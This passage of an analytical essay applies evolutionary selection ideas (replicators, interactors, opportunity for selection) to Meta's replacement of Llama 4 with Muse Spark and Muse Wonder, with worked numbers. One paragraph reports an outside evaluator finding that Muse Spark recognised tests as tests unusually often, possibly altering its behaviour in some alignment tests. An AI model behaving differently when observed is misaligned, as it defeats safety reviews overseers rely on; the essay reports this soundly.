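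Llama 4's weakness probably prompted the change. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* repeats an Axios report that Meta intended its next models to help it catch up after Llama 4 fell significantly behind. If so, the models' failure caused a change in the company, and the new managers then decided which line to continue. The poor results did not end the Llama line by themselves, because Meta could have kept the old team and asked it to repair the models, much as OpenAI went back to an earlier checkpoint when its GPT-4o update failed.

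### What passed to Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes nine months of rebuilding its pretraining software and methods, with improvements to model architecture, training procedure and data selection. Ars Technica called Muse Spark a "clean break" from Llama in *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

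The break may not have been so clean. Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's size, architecture or training data, as *Life After Llama* points out, so outsiders can't tell whether it reused Llama's text collection, human ratings or code. Muse Spark probably took none of Llama's weights, because engineers normally can't continue training old weights after a thorough change of architecture. But it would be surprising if Meta had carried nothing over to its next model after training four generations of Llama. Some of the staff presumably stayed, with what they had learned.

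Meta reports that its engineers tested the new recipe by training a series of small models and fitting a scaling law to them, which is a curve relating the computing power spent on training to the resulting performance. They used the curve to compare how much computing power different recipes need to reach the same performance. By this measure, the new recipe needed less than a tenth as much as Llama 4 Maverick's.

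In Hull's terms, the recipe is the replicator here, because it passed from the small models to the large one. The small models are the likely interactors, because engineers trained and scored them, much like the trial models in OpenAI's tests of single training changes. Meta doesn't say when it compared the recipes. If it did so before training Muse Spark, the small models helped decide what Muse Spark would be. If it did so afterwards, the comparison only confirmed a choice already made on other grounds.

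Muse Spark then had to pass a safety review. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a version from shortly before the launch and reported that it recognised tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. Meta found some early evidence that this changed the model's behaviour in a small subset of alignment tests, but decided that it did not justify delaying the release. Unlike a pale moth, a model that can behave differently when it is being observed may pass a review because of traits it shows only during the review, and those traits would then affect whether Meta builds on it.

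Meta AI switched to the new model at once. Meta's announcement for the general public, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), promises the assistant a new look, two ways of answering (instant and thinking), and help with shopping. It doesn't mention the assistant's character. ARY News reported that Muse Spark would replace the Llama models behind Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook in the following weeks.

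### Open, closed and open again

Llama had made Meta the best-known American publisher of open weights, but Muse Spark was closed. According to the Axios report, Meta planned to keep its new models closed at first to manage safety risks and protect their specifications, and to publish open versions later.

In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. *Meta releases Muse Glimmer AI to challenge closed superintelligence models* (Shah, 2026) describes it as a compressed model based on Muse Spark 1.2, so it inherited something from that model. Users may modify it and sell what they make with few restrictions. Meta released the larger Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Its licence has commercial limits, though many developers can use it for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to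 Date* (2026). Meta also gave it extra safety training, so it is not simply a copy of the closed model. On 12 October Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026).

Openness therefore disappeared when the line changed and returned while the new line continued. It was more a matter of company policy than a trait of any line of models, and Zuckerberg seems to have made the final decision on it. He published an essay of more than 6,000 words defending openness on the day Glimmer came out.

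Openness also affects what it means for a line to end. Meta's developer site still offered Llama 4 for download after Glimmer's release, and Meta's *Llama 4* page recommends it for its speed and low cost. As far as outsiders can tell, the Llama line ended inside Meta, but descendants made by others may continue for years.

### Whose fate matches what Meta copied?

Meta has since carried out a second succession, from Muse Spark to Muse Wonder, in which the line continued. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents the new model as building on Muse Spark's approach to pretraining and reinforcement learning, with larger and stronger base models (the networks that pretraining produces). A larger network needs its own pretraining run, so Wonder presumably inherited Spark's methods and not its weights.

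| | Llama 4 to Muse Spark | Muse Spark to Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| The models | Weak results in public and, reportedly, inside Meta | Steady gains, by Meta's account |
| The assistant, Meta AI | Stayed in service | Stayed in service |
| The company | Stayed in business | Stayed in business |
| The assistant's persona | Not known | Not known |
| What Meta passed on | Nothing that it has disclosed | Its approach to pretraining and reinforcement learning |

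The company and the assistant survived both successions, so their survival can't explain why Meta dropped one approach and kept the other. The models' results differ, which favours the checkpoint, or the small test models that stood in for it, over the product and the company as the interactor.

Meta AI's popularity would be weak evidence about the models in any case, because the assistant reaches people through apps that billions already use to talk to friends. Someone who taps its icon in a WhatsApp group has not chosen Llama over GPT-4o, and may not notice when Meta replaces Llama with Muse Spark.

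But Llama 4 was also a released product, and it did badly. Because its weights were open, we can't tell from Maverick's reception whether users were judging the product or the checkpoint. Behemoth is more useful evidence because the public never used it, so its poor results can only have come from tests inside the laboratory. Meta abandoned it along with the models that had disappointed users.

The timing of the Muse models is also evidence against the market deciding success. On the day Meta launched Muse Spark, it said it already had larger models in development, so customers' opinions of Muse Spark cannot have been the reason to begin a successor. A bad reception might still have led Meta to stop the work, as perhaps happened with Behemoth. There was no sign of a great public success either. When Glimmer came out in August, Ars Technica ran a headline about Meta's "struggling AI strategy",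 and Meta still released Wonder two months later.

Meta could pay for a complete rebuilding after a weak generation because most of its income comes from advertising. Its wealth helps explain why Llama 4 had a successor at all, but not why the successor used a new recipe. If a rival had gone out of business after releasing a model as weak as Llama 4, the case for firms as interactors would be stronger.

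There is almost no evidence about the persona. The closest example is the manner of the experimental Maverick, which Meta tuned to win votes. It won them, but Meta released a different version. Users later saw Llama's manner replaced by Muse Spark's under the same name, but Meta has not said whether it tried to keep the character the same.

The team is another possible unit. The new laboratory dropped a line it had inherited and continued one it had started. People often prefer their own work, and if Wang's staff stopped testing Behemoth because others had built it, Behemoth's qualities had little to do with the decision. The dates weaken this explanation, because the *Wall Street Journal* reported the trouble with Behemoth in May 2025, before Meta announced the new laboratory. They don't rule it out, because the original makers might have repaired the model.

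Poor results and new managers arrived at almost the same time, and one succession cannot separate their effects. Separating them would take a laboratory that changed its managers after a good model or kept them after a bad one. Much of the account of Behemoth also rests on unnamed sources, and Meta is unusual in not needing its models to pay for themselves. The market might influence the decision more at a developer that depends on selling access to its models. Meta's case still rules out the general claim that a line of models continues as long as its product and its developer do.

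### How much room does selection have?

Before it released Llama 4, Meta had tested 27 variants privately on Chatbot Arena, whereas only a few companies compete to sell the most capable models. One might conclude that the laboratory decides more than the market, simply because it rejects more candidates. Biologists measure how much room a process leaves for selection with a quantity called the opportunity for selection,

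I = variance of fitness / (mean fitness)².

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for Meta. If a developer builds on one of 27 variants and drops the rest, that variant has a fitness of 1 and the others have 0. The mean fitness is 1/27 and the variance is 26/729. Dividing the variance by the square of the mean gives I = 26.

Suppose four rival products start with equal shares of a market and end with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. If we measure each product's fitness by its final share divided by its starting share, the values are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Their mean is 1 and their variance is 0.2, so I = 0.2. By this measure, there is 130 times as much room for selection in the laboratory as in the market.

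The value of I limits the covariance in the Price equation. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of relative fitness is √I. Selection can therefore shift the average by at most √I standard deviations of the trait, which is about 5.1 for the variants and about 0.45 for the products.

Selection can reach the larger limit only in the unusual case where 26 variants are identical and the chosen one differs. With normally distributed variants, the shift is about two standard deviations, as with the leaderboard scores, and it is smaller if the scores are noisy.

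A more serious difficulty is that the two limits use different units, the standard deviation among sibling variants and the standard deviation among rival products. The first may be far smaller, because siblings usually share a pretraining run and most of their data, while rival companies use different runs and data. The table puts both limits on the products' scale.

| | One of 27 variants | Four rival products |
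|---|---|---|
| Opportunity for selection, I | 26 | 0.2 |
| Largest shift, in each group's own standard deviations | 5.1 | 0.45 |
| Largest shift on the products' scale, if variants vary a fifth as much | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Largest shift on the products' scale, if variants vary a twentieth as much | 0.25 | 0.45 |

If the variants vary a fifth as much as the products, the laboratory's limit is still more than twice the market's. If they vary a twentieth as much, the market's limit is higher. The two limits are equal when the variants vary about an eleventh as much as the products.

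A count of rejected candidates shows where success is decided only if we also know how much the candidates differ. If a developer made 27 copies of one checkpoint and threw away 26, the value of I would still be 26, even though it would make no difference which copy was kept.

Meta's change of recipe supports the same point with the opposite case. If Meta had only two recipes to choose between, Llama's and the new one, and adopted one, then I = 1, a small fraction of the value for 27 variants. Yet the new recipe needed less than a tenth of the computing power for the same performance, and variants that share a recipe are very unlikely to differ by that much. Selection does not account for the whole improvement, because engineers had to design the better recipe before anyone could choose it.

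The value of I also depends on how far ahead one measures fitness. If none of Llama 4's variants passed anything on to Muse Spark, all 27 ultimately had zero fitness, so the mean is zero and I is undefined. If one measures only up to the release in April 2025, the choice among the variants may have mattered a good deal, for instance to Maverick's reputation. Nobody outside Meta can say how much without the scores of the variants it rejected.
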